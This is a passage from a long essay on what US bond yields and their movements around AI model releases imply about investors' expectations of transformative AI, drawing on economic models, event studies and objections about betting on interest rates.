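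Chow and colleagues concede this objection for aligned AI, but reply that unaligned AI would still raise interest rates, because people would not be alive to use the new goods. Their data also count against the objection. Past growth brought new goods too, from mobile phones to new medicines, yet real rates still seem to have risen with expected growth, though only by about half a percentage point for each point of growth. For the effect to disappear altogether, new goods would have to make up a much larger share of growth from AI than of growth in recent decades. That is possible, since an AI that speeds up research would be unusually good at inventing things, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure that share in advance.

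A similar problem arises if people care mostly about how much they have compared with others. If AI made everyone ten times richer at once, nobody's relative position would change, and an extra dollar would be worth as much to them as before. Chow and colleagues answer that few people care only about their relative position, so interest rates would still rise somewhat.

They also considered the possibility that ordinary households do not foresee transformative AI. Interest rates could still rise in that case if professional investors do.

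### Maresca's two models

The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of how the expectation of transformative AI affects interest rates, with opposite results. The earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI will take over the work people now do, and that the income from this work will go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to build up wealth beforehand. This raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

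A rush to save can raise interest rates, though more saving normally lowers them, apparently because people are competing to own productive assets rather than to lend. Suppose a machine earns its owner 3% a year in rent, and owning it also brings a claim on future AI income worth another 9% a year. Nobody will lend at 3% if they could buy a machine instead, so borrowers have to offer about 12%. In the model, interest rates do rise far above the rent that capital earns.

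This model makes the low yields of 2022 even harder to reconcile with short timelines. But the result depends on how the model divides AI income. If governments taxed that income heavily, or if people's shares did not depend on what they already owned, people would have much less reason to compete for wealth before AI arrives.

In Maresca's 2026 model, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% a year to more than 20%. Long-term yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Maresca therefore advises caution about inferring investors' expectations from bond yields.

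In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, such as shares in AI companies. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may not own such assets, and AI may make their work less valuable. They expect to be poorer even though the economy is booming, so they want to save more.

A small example gives similar numbers. Suppose savers consume $60 today and shareholders consume $40. Next year AI raises total consumption to $111, but savers' consumption falls 1%, to $59.40, while shareholders' rises 29%, to $51.60. With σ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of zero (1% − 1%) if savers alone set it, and 30% (1% + 29%) if shareholders do.

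So it matters a great deal why shareholders wouldn't borrow from savers, since they expect to be 29% richer within a year and could borrow at zero interest. If they borrowed freely, they would bid the interest rate up. Chow and colleagues made this reply to the inequality objection in 2023, before Maresca's models existed. They argued that asset prices reflect investors' wishes roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite becomes extremely rich, its wish to spend early should dominate. They added that growth of 30% or more could not happen without benefits across the whole economy.

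The reply is strong if the gains are nearly certain. But in Maresca's 2026 model, shares return more than 20% above the safe rate, which implies that shareholders face enormous risk, and people who might lose much of their wealth are wary of debt. Lenders may also refuse to accept hoped-for AI wealth as collateral. The second part of the reply is weaker at 11% growth than at 30%, because an economy could grow by 11% for some years while many workers lost out.

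Chow and colleagues also looked at models in which people face different risks and can't fully insure against them. In the simplest of these, interest rates are lower at every rate of growth than they would be with full insurance, but they rise just as steeply when growth speeds up. That result requires each person's own risks to be unrelated to how well the economy is doing. AI that replaced workers while enriching shareholders would violate that condition, because many people would lose their jobs in the same boom that raised total output.

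Interest rates could fall even if everyone gained from AI and nobody feared unemployment. Rich households save a larger share of any extra income than poor ones do, so if most of the gains go to the rich, total saving rises and pushes rates down. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this version of the argument to the economist Ricardo Caballero.

Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range runs from about zero to 16%, and the actual yield of about 3% is well inside it.

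### Which timelines today's yield rules out

We can use a yield to exclude a timeline only if we rule out most of these complications. Under the assumptions of the 2023 model, the calculation is easy to repeat with current figures. The table shows what constant annual probability of transformative AI would explain the thirty-year yield of 3.19%. The answer depends on what the yield would have been without any prospect of transformative AI, so the table uses three possible values for that baseline.

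| Thirty-year yield without transformative AI | Part of the yield due to AI | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8%, as in the 2023 model | 0.4 points | 4% | 12% |
| 1.6%, the yield at the end of 2022 | 1.6 points | 16% | 41% |
| 0% | 3.2 points | 30% | 65% |

The row for 1.6% attributes the whole rise since 2022 to AI, which is almost certainly too much, given the other causes. But the ten-year yield, which was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, gives nearly the same answer, a 15% chance within ten years. The row for 0% comes close to Cotra's forecast of a 63% chance of transformative AI over thirty years. Investors could therefore hold Cotra's view today if real rates would be about zero without AI. That would be unusually low for a time when the government is borrowing heavily and the Federal Reserve is raising rates, though yields were even lower in 2021.

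Much shorter timelines do not fit the observed thirty-year yield. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to that yield, so the yield without AI would have to be about −3%. With a 50% chance within five years, it would have to be about −10%. Monetary policy, government debt and errors in the model might together explain a gap of two or three points, but not one of 13.

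The result hardly depends on how strongly people smooth their consumption. With σ between 0.5 and 2, the 41% in the table stays between 39% and 45%, because at any of these values money is worth very little after years of 30% growth. The speed of growth matters more. If aligned AI raised growth to only 10% a year, the same yield would fit a 52% chance within thirty years.

If new goods keep money valuable, or if the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose from an AI boom, yields of 3% are compatible with any timeline for aligned AI. A high risk of extinction is harder to reconcile with such yields, because every model that Chow and colleagues reviewed links a higher risk of death to higher interest rates. Assuming a starting yield of 1.6%, today's thirty-year yield is compatible with at most a 37% chance of extinction within thirty years. That limit fails if investors also fear disasters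 that people would survive, because such fears make safe bonds more attractive and could offset the effect of extinction risk.

The bond market gives fairly good evidence that investors as a group do not expect AI to cause either explosive growth with widely shared gains or extinction within the next ten years. We can't tell from yields whether investors see a 10% or a 40% chance of either within thirty years, because ordinary changes in monetary policy and government borrowing move yields by as much as that difference would. A thirty-year real yield of 8% would be much harder to explain without AI, since none of the inflation-linked yields that Chow and colleagues collected had ever passed 5%.

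## How bond yields move when AI models are released

An event study of bond yields avoids some of the difficulties of interpreting their level. The Ramsey rule implies that an unexpectedly impressive AI model should push yields up, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of new models.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their study covers thirty dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. These four developers ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard. More than half of the dates fall in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose releases over events such as earnings reports because a release provides news about what AI can do and relatively little about any company's finances.

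The study tracks yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, then repeats the analysis with 15 days on each side. The windows start before the release because news leaks. For example, the evaluation organisation METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Windows this long overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so nearly every day in one window is also in the other. With 30 days on each side, the average trading day falls into more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression, which describes the change in a yield on one day as

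Δy = (sum of αⱼ over all releases whose windows include that day) + ε

where j is the number of days since the release (negative before it), αⱼ is the typical change on that day of a window, and ε is unrelated news. On 7 August, for example, the regression adds the typical change on a release day to the typical change two days after one. Adding up the αs from the start of the window gives the total movement around a typical release. The method assumes that releases have similar effects and that these effects simply add up, which Andrews and Farboodi accept is an imperfect solution.

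In simple averages, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities. That is a substantial movement for a government bond, since a ten-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a bond with a single payment in twenty years by about 2%. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, in line with Christensen and Rudebusch's finding for expected real rates.

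### Whether the fall could be chance

Many other things moved bond yields in these years, so Andrews and Farboodi calculate p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a movement at least this large if releases had nothing to do with yields. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, though some accept 0.10 as weak evidence.

One of their tests draws 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real ones, and checks how often the fake dates produce an equally large movement. This assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which would be wrong if developers rushed out models in response to their rivals. Another test keeps the real dates and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period, but makes no assumption about how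 developers choose dates. It leaves out the last eight release dates because it needs many months of data after each one.

Anyone who tests a dozen maturities will probably find one that looks significant by luck, so the p-values in the table correct for this. The table also splits the releases by whether forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
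|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AI date | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier AI date | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AI date | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later AI date | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all thirty releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. Neither test gives a significant result for the longer window, which is the study's baseline. Doubling the smaller p-value from each test, to account for trying two windows, gives 0.078 for random dates and 0.16 for shifted yields. This is only suggestive evidence that yields fall around releases in general.

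### Faster and slower progress

The evidence is stronger for releases that made AI seem closer. Andrews and Farboodi identified these releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events without betting money. One Metaculus question asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median answer moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before each release and 15 days after it.

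Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast date for AI moved earlier, and barely moved around the other 13. For the 17, doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.014 with random dates and 0.06 with shifted yields. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test compares the ranking of all 30 releases by change in forecast date with their ranking by change in yields. With 15 days on each side of a release, the correlation for ten-year inflation-protected bonds is 0.61, meaning that yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by more. The corrected p-value across all maturities is 0.003. With 30 days on each side, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441.

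Andrews and Farboodi tried several ways to make the result for the 17 releases disappear:

- They left out each date in turn, including 14 March 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The fall remained similar in size. Leaving out two or three dates could remove its statistical significance but not its direction.
- They adjusted for surprises in economic data, expected stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The fall stayed significant at longer maturities.
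- They drew the fake dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic reports or Treasury auctions, in case developers time their releases around such events. The fall again stayed significant for long-term bonds.
- They looked separately at the period to the end of 2023, at 2024 and at 2025. Yields fell in all three, though 2024 had only three releases that brought the AI date forward.

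Trading in Treasury bonds was no heavier than usual around releases.

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly tracked the average for the fake dates, apart from short periods early in the window. This is only weak evidence that the releases didn't affect share prices. If the discount rate on the $100 share in the first section fell by 0.1 percentage points, its price would rise to $102. An index that moves by 1% a day typically moves by nearly 8% over 60 days. Averaging over thirty releases only reduces this to about 1.4%, even if the windows don't overlap, so a real gain of 2% could easily go unnoticed.

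### How the result changed after 2025

*Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of a 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi, averaged yields over 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and found a fall of more than 12 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi suggested in the abstract that the releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. The September 2025 version, retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used medians instead, which are less sensitive to a few extreme dates. With 15 days on each side of a release, the p-value was 0.038 for thirty-year Treasury bonds and 0.150 for ten-year bonds. Neither figure was corrected for the number of maturities tested.

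The September version also found that yields did not move by larger amounts than usual around releases, although they fell more often. Andrews and Farboodi had expected some releases to raise yields a lot and others to lower them a lot.

People soon interpreted the result in very different ways. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution introduced Andrews and Farboodi's September abstract by answering the question in the title with "No". But PIMCO cited the same evidence to support its view that AI can lower rates and still raise growth.

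The 2026 version has twice as many release dates and adds the regression for overlapping windows, the test with shifted yields and the split by Metaculus forecasts. The split makes it hard to argue that yields fell simply because investors were disappointed. If investors were learning that AI was worse than they had hoped, yields should have fallen most when forecasters moved their forecast dates for AI later, but they fell when forecasters moved them earlier. Investors could still have been disappointed by models that impressed forecasters.

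Some of the dates also changed between versions. The date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024. For OpenAI's o1, the 2025 versions used the full release in December 2024, while the 2026 version uses the preview in September. Either choice is reasonable, but with so few events, such choices can affect a p-value. In favour of the newer result, Andrews and Farboodi were already using the 15-day window in 2025, so they did not pick it after seeing the new data.

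### Lower growth or less danger

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall with a model close to the Ramsey rule. They look at the interest rate that bond prices imply for a loan starting ten years from now, because AI's effect on growth may take time to appear. In simplified form, this rate is

f = ρ + δ + σg

where δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome that makes money worthless, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs more, and the chance of such an outcome is left out of ρ. Around the average release, f fell by 0.098 percentage points more than on other dates. If σ is 2, expected growth g has to fall by 0.049 points a year to explain this. Alternatively, δ has to fall by 0.098 points a year.

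More uncertainty about growth could also lower interest rates, but it appears to explain little of this fall. In this model, uncertainty lowers rates more for longer loans, because differences in growth compound, yet the fall was almost equally large for loans ending in year 11 and year 20.

The totals over thirty releases are hard to believe. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so someone who began by expecting 2% would now expect about 0.5%. The yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance, δ, would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or 59% over thirty years. That alone would have added about three points to real yields, but the thirty-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions implausible.

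As noted earlier, a change in the probability of extreme outcomes doesn't affect the relative price of two payments due at the same time. But around releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes can't fully explain the fall in yields. Lower expected inflation probably caused part of the fall in ordinary yields.

Thirty lasting falls of ten basis points, one around each release, would together have lowered yields by three percentage points. But the ten-year real yield was about 1.6% at the end of 2022 and about 1.8% in November 2025, so if the falls lasted, it must have risen by roughly as much at other times. One possible reason is that investors expect steady progress, so a month without an impressive model disappoints them and raises yields.

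Another possible reason is that borrowing for data centres raises yields, but companies don't announce the borrowing on the days they release models. Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt in 2026 by June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), and analysts partly blamed AI investment for a May sell-off that took the thirty-year Treasury yield to its highest level since 2007. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how long-term corporate bonds, among other channels, add to the supply of debt that investors have to absorb. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that this effect is strongest when investors treat AI companies' bonds as close substitutes for Treasury bonds, and that the two have become less alike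 since autumn 2025.

### More saving by the wealthy

Good news about AI can also lower yields by changing who has the money, because the people who set the price of safe bonds lose out, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or because the rich save much of what they gain.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models saving by the rich. AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. In the July 2026 revision, Caballero gives the long-run interest rate as

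R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is capital owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. Suppose ρ is 4% and θW is one-third, which gives an interest rate of 3%. If the owners' wealth triples, θW rises to 1 and the rate falls to 2%. Nobody has to expect slower growth, and wages can rise even though workers receive a smaller share of income.

The revised model fits the bond data less well than this equation suggests. In the model, the interest rate rises during an AI investment boom because companies need money to build data centres and other equipment, and it falls below its original level only after enough capital is in place. Good news about AI should therefore raise real rates for the next few years and lower them later. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that brought the AI date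 forward. Saving by the wealthy could still explain part of the fall in long-term yields, but this model doesn't explain the fall in short-term real yields.

### Safer government finances

A yield also includes compensation for the risk of lending to a particular government. In the blog post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig argue that good AI news makes US government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue far more than spending. They cite official estimates from the Congressional Budget Office that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, by only $43 billion.

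In their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year raises the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. They estimate that this would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, though a later passage in the same post gives 101. Proportionally, a fall of ten basis points would need only 0.010 to 0.014 points of extra growth. Over thirty releases, that adds up to between 0.3 and 0.4 points, which is far more plausible than a loss of 1.47. Under this calculation, falling yields would mean that investors expect more growth, not less.

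The explanation depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. They also argue that uncertainty about growth could by itself raise the value of government debt, because a rise in growth helps the budget more than an equal fall hurts it. Yields could then fall even if investors didn't expect faster growth.

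Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that US government debt had become safer. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so a swap on this debt should get cheaper when default becomes less likely. The price of five-year swaps mostly tracked the average for the fake dates, although five-year Treasury yields fell. Safer government debt might also widen the gap between corporate and government yields, because companies would not benefit as much. The gap narrowed slightly, but not significantly, around the 17 releases that brought the AI date forward, and widened significantly around the other 13.

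This evidence counts against the budget explanation but does not refute it. AI news can also change the risk of lending to companies, so the gap is hard to interpret. The swap test also measures default risk, whereas Kung and Paron expect most of the effect to come from other sources. They divide the fall in yields into lower expected inflation, a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and a higher value investors place on a safe asset that is easy to sell. Long-term inflation expectations fell around the 17 releases, though only weakly. Short-term expectations rose slightly, which fits their account less well.

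### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. Nearly all the models in the 2025 sample were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open models from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, giving a sample of 24 closed and 23 open models released between November 2022 and August 2025. The table shows the estimated change in yields, in basis points, from 15 business days before a release to 15 days after it, relative to the general trend.

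| Bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year Treasury | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5 |
| Ten-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32 |
| Thirty-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30 |
| Thirty-year inflation-protected | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

For thirty-year Treasury bonds, the fall in yields around closed releases has a p-value of 0.01, the rise around open releases has a p-value of 0.06, and the difference between the two has a p-value below 0.01. Simulations suggest that the margins of error are slightly too narrow. When Björkegren pools all 47 models, the effect is close to zero. That could remove much of the problem with the cumulative total, since open releases would have raised yields about as often as closed ones lowered them.

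Open models tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China, so Björkegren also splits the sample by performance, by distance from the best model available and by the direction of the Metaculus forecast, and compares Chinese with other open models. None of these splits shows a consistent difference. The Metaculus result seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but if open and closed releases move yields in opposite directions, a split that combines them could hide an effect that exists only for closed models. Björkegren's estimates point that way but are very imprecise.

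Overlapping windows are a serious problem here. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and a closed one, GPT-5, two days later. Their windows share 29 of their 31 days, yet the regression has to assign them opposite effects, which it can do only by relying on other releases that are further apart. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates for Meta and DeepSeek to their own 30, yields still fell around releases that brought the AI date forward, but the evidence was weaker.

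If the pattern is real, AI progress alone can't easily explain it, since open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build their own systems, and that those companies might borrow to do so, which would raise yields. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely or to be more dangerous, and under the Ramsey rule either belief would raise yields. Inflation expectations also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, which helps explain why ordinary Treasury yields moved more than inflation-protected yields.

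### Data that could separate the explanations

Even a perfect measurement of the fall in yields would not show whether investors had become more pessimistic about growth, less afraid of extinction or more confident in the government's finances. But each explanation has other implications that researchers could check.

| Reason for lower yields | What else should happen after a release |
|---|---|
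| Investors expect less growth | Professional forecasters lower their long-run growth forecasts |
| Investors see less risk of extinction | Surveys of investors show less fear of it, and safe payments due in the same year gain value in the same proportion |
| People who set bond prices expect to lose from AI | People in jobs exposed to AI save more and buy more bonds |
| The wealthy save more | Rich households buy more bonds, and their total saving rises |
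| US government finances look safer | US yields fall relative to those of governments that gain less revenue from growth |

Metaculus has a question on when world product will first grow by more than 30% in a year, which is closer to what bondholders should care about. But only 144 people had answered it by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the question on general AI. A larger panel that forecast both AI progress and economic growth would show whether people who expect faster progress also expect to be richer.

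Better forecasts could also help explain why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were actually good news too, only weaker. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the probability on that question rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. But the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first seven releases.

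The most useful check would be to study new releases, with the dates, windows and tests fixed in advance. Models released in 2026 could be used, since both studies end before then. If the earlier patterns are real, yields should on average have fallen around the release of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and risen around the release of open ones such as Kimi K3. No single release can show whether the patterns are real, because other news also moves yields, as it did in the days after Astra came out.

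## Whether investors have reason to price in transformative AI

Bond yields can reflect investors' AI timelines only if people who expect transformative AI act on that expectation in the market. In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues suggested that such people could bet that real interest rates will rise, or borrow at today's rates and spend the money before the AI arrives. If hardly anyone does either, that looks like evidence that few investors expect transformative AI soon. But critics of the post gave several reasons why an investor might expect it and still not move the price.

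### The bet against bonds

The usual way to bet on rising rates is to borrow a bond, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply after its price has fallen. Chow and colleagues estimated how much money is at stake in US Treasuries alone:

1. When yields rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, the average number of years until its payments arrive. For privately held Treasuries, the average duration is about four years.
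2. A rise of three points, the effect of Cotra's timelines in the 2023 model, would therefore lower the value of these bonds by 12%.
3. Private investors held about $17 trillion of them, so they would lose about $2 trillion.
4. About 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates comes from bonds with more than ten years left. Counting only those, and rounding down, gives $1 trillion.

Bondholders would lose $1 trillion from the rise in yields. Traders who predicted the rise could gain only part of that amount, because their own selling would push yields up as they built their positions.

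The possible gains for a single investor are still large. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in yields would return 162% on a triple-leveraged fund that bets against long-term Treasuries. But their shortcut, which multiplies a bond's duration by the change in yield, is less accurate for large changes. It gives a 60% loss for bonds with a duration of twenty years, whereas a single payment due in twenty years would lose about 44% of its value if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

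A commenter on the appendix *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* noted that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year. Someone who expected transformative AI might well have preferred those shares to a bet against government bonds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds, but another participant in the debate reported that the people they knew who expected transformative AI mostly bought AI shares. If that is typical, bond yields would be among the last prices to reflect this expectation.

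The bond bet paid off after 2022. By November 2026, long-term real yields had risen enough to lower the price of a single payment due in twenty years by about 27%. But AI timelines probably explain little of that rise, so the people who made the bet may have been right about rates for the wrong reason.

### Profits that come too late

An investor who bets correctly on transformative AI may have no use for the winnings, because the AI could kill everyone or make everyone so rich that they don't need the money.

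In an extreme case of this objection, everyone knows that an asset will pay $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, when money will be useless. Whoever owns it then will get nothing of value, so nobody will pay for it the day before, or on any earlier day. The asset is therefore worthless today, even if everyone is certain that the AI will arrive next year.

Chow and colleagues reply that a bet on interest rates pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. Suppose an investor bets in 2026, in 2030 other investors begin to expect transformative AI, and it arrives in 2036. The investor can collect in 2030 and has six years to enjoy the money before transformative AI arrives.

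On this reply, the bet's value depends partly on whether other investors catch on before transformative AI arrives. Suppose someone is certain that it is coming and can pay $1 for a bet that returns $3 when rates rise. If other investors catch on early, the $3 keeps its full value. If they don't, rates rise only when the AI arrives. By then everyone is ten times richer, and with the smoothing parameter σ at 1, the $3 is worth 30 cents in today's terms. The bet is worth making if the chance of others catching on early is above 26%, or above 33% if the AI would kill everyone.

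The objection makes the bet less attractive, but rules it out only for people who think other investors are likely to stay unconvinced until the end. That might happen if AI went from ordinary to extremely powerful within days. Chow and colleagues accept that prices might then never have time to correct, but say that anyone who declines the bet for this reason must believe both that AI will take off that fast and that other investors will miss the signs beforehand.

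Rates could also rise without any speculation, because people who expect abundance or extinction save less. But a great many people would have to save less for rates to rise noticeably. The world now saves more than $30 trillion a year, at least a quarter of what it produces. If wealthy believers together spent an extra $100 billion a year, they would reduce world saving by about 0.3%.

### Borrowing to spend now

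Borrowing works even if nobody else ever changes their mind, because the borrower gets the money before transformative AI arrives and may never have to repay it. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to fund AI safety research. They call this "impatient philanthropy", in contrast to Philip Trammell's "patient philanthropy", in which donors invest for a long time and give later.

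An ordinary person gains little by spending more now because of a risk of extinction. Suppose someone has $5 million to last fifty years, earns no interest, and sees a 50% chance that humanity will die out in five years. Without that risk, the best plan is to spend $100,000 a year. With it, and with σ at 1, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. Switching plans helps this person only as much as spending 3% more every year under the old plan would. Modest borrowing costs or lost investment returns could cancel the gain, so even people who fear extinction is near may not change their saving much.

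A philanthropist who funds AI safety has a better reason to borrow and spend sooner, because the research is of little use once transformative AI has arrived. But few lenders would give a charity a thirty-year loan at the government's interest rate, and the sums would be tiny compared with the Treasury market.

### Losing for years before being right

A bet can also fail because it takes too long to pay off. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its clients' money and bets the same amount against inflation-protected bonds that yield 3% and make a single payment in twenty years. The fund replaces the bonds as they age. The manager correctly foresees that investors will come to expect transformative AI within ten years, and that the yield will then be 6%.

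But for the first three years, a weak economy lowers the yield to 2%. The bonds gain 22% and the fund shrinks to $78 million. (This leaves out the interest the fund earns on its cash and the yield it owes on the borrowed bonds, which partly cancel out.) The clients can't tell whether the manager is early or wrong, because the losses would be the same, so they ask for their money back. To repay them, the fund has to buy back the bonds, which pushes the yield a little further down, away from the manager's correct forecast.

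If the clients had stayed, they would have had $144 million after ten years. That is a gain of only 3.7% a year, so leaving might have been sensible even for clients who believed the manager. Betting $200 million would have doubled the final gain, but the fund would have been down 43% after three years, and its lenders might then have closed the bet.

Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for such obstacles, which include the costs, risks and delays that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market could move against an investor first and force them to close their position. One commenter on their post wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, uses the firm's money for bets on interest rates that could last several years. An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and find someone to provide at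 least hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some investors, though, can act on an expectation of higher rates without borrowing bonds or answering to nervous clients. An insurer or a wealthy family, for example, can own fewer long-term bonds. If enough of them did so, yields would rise even if no hedge funds took part. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it works less well for pension funds, because short-term bonds are risky for anyone who owes inflation-linked pensions.

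An investor who correctly predicts transformative AI could still lose money by betting that interest rates will rise, if AI lowers the safe interest rate as it does in Maresca's 2026 model.

### How much money the believers have

One commenter in the 2023 debate doubted that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s controlled even $1 trillion. Even if they all bought into chip, cloud and AI companies, they could afford only a small part of those industries. Investors who didn't share their view would sell to them once prices rose, which would keep prices from rising much further.

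Defenders of market efficiency answer that prices depend on what the best-informed traders think, not on what most people think. Evidence from the Iowa election market and Polymarket supports this argument, since a minority of traders seems to have kept prices accurate in both.

When a market settles quickly, informed traders can win, reinvest and attract imitators. Suppose such traders start with 1% of the money in a market, and each settled bet makes their money grow by 20% relative to everyone else's. They would own half of the money after about 25 bets. This would take about two years with one bet a month, and about 250 years with one bet a decade.

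Investors who expect rapid AI progress have already made some of their gains, because AI shares have risen enormously since 2023. The $1 trillion estimate may therefore be out of date. A better estimate is hard to make, since most of Nvidia's shareholders probably expect good profits but not transformative AI.

How much money they would need also depends on the market. A trillion dollars is about 6% of the $17 trillion in Treasuries that private investors held in 2023. The market for inflation-protected bonds is much smaller, so just as the Federal Reserve seems to have moved yields there, a determined minority might move them too, at least until other investors took the opposite side.

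### Whether bond traders think about it at all

All of these objections assume that someone in the market has considered transformative AI and decided not to bet on it, which another commenter on the 2023 post doubted. The commenter argued that share prices are informative because many people study companies for a living and those who do it well get more money to trade with. If nobody at a trading firm has estimated the probability of transformative AI, bond prices contain no information about it. An observer can't tell from the yield alone whether traders carefully settled on a probability of 1% or never considered the question.

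Others replied that traders have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities they have ignored, especially with so much money at stake. One mentioned that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had justified its technology investments by claiming something like that transformative AI was coming soon. They thought that some investors had a view about the next five or ten years, but that practically nobody had one about the next thirty.

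The incentive to study when transformative AI will arrive may be weaker than it looks. A commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues pointed out that analysts earn money by working out which of two shares is the better buy, not whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%, because the only advice that follows from the latter is for clients to save less and spend more. Trading firms also have little reason to study the question if the long wait and the risk of useless winnings make the bond bet unattractive.

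Both sides cited the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. One commenter recalled that nearly everyone they knew had expected serious disruption well before then, and that a post on the same forum had raised the alarm on 26 January. Another answered that investors had sensibly waited for evidence of spread outside China. The first day on which at least three other countries each reported ten or more new cases was 21 February. A third commenter recalled that members of the rationalist community, many of whom worried about the virus early, had held a forecasting tournament in mid-January, and that only one participant had thought Covid more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

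Investors were therefore at most a few weeks late. They could overlook transformative AI for much longer, because nobody has seen it before, whereas epidemics are a familiar danger and the case counts arrived daily.

The objection was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Since then, central bankers and large bond investors such as PIMCO have publicly debated how AI affects interest rates, and the heads of the leading AI developers have warned about its dangers. But most of the debate about interest rates concerns data-centre borrowing, productivity and jobs, so bond traders could be paying close attention to AI while giving little thought to 30% growth or extinction.

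### What people expect AI to do to growth

Yields could also be low because most people, including most investors, do not expect AI to change the economy much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Basil Halperin, asked 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

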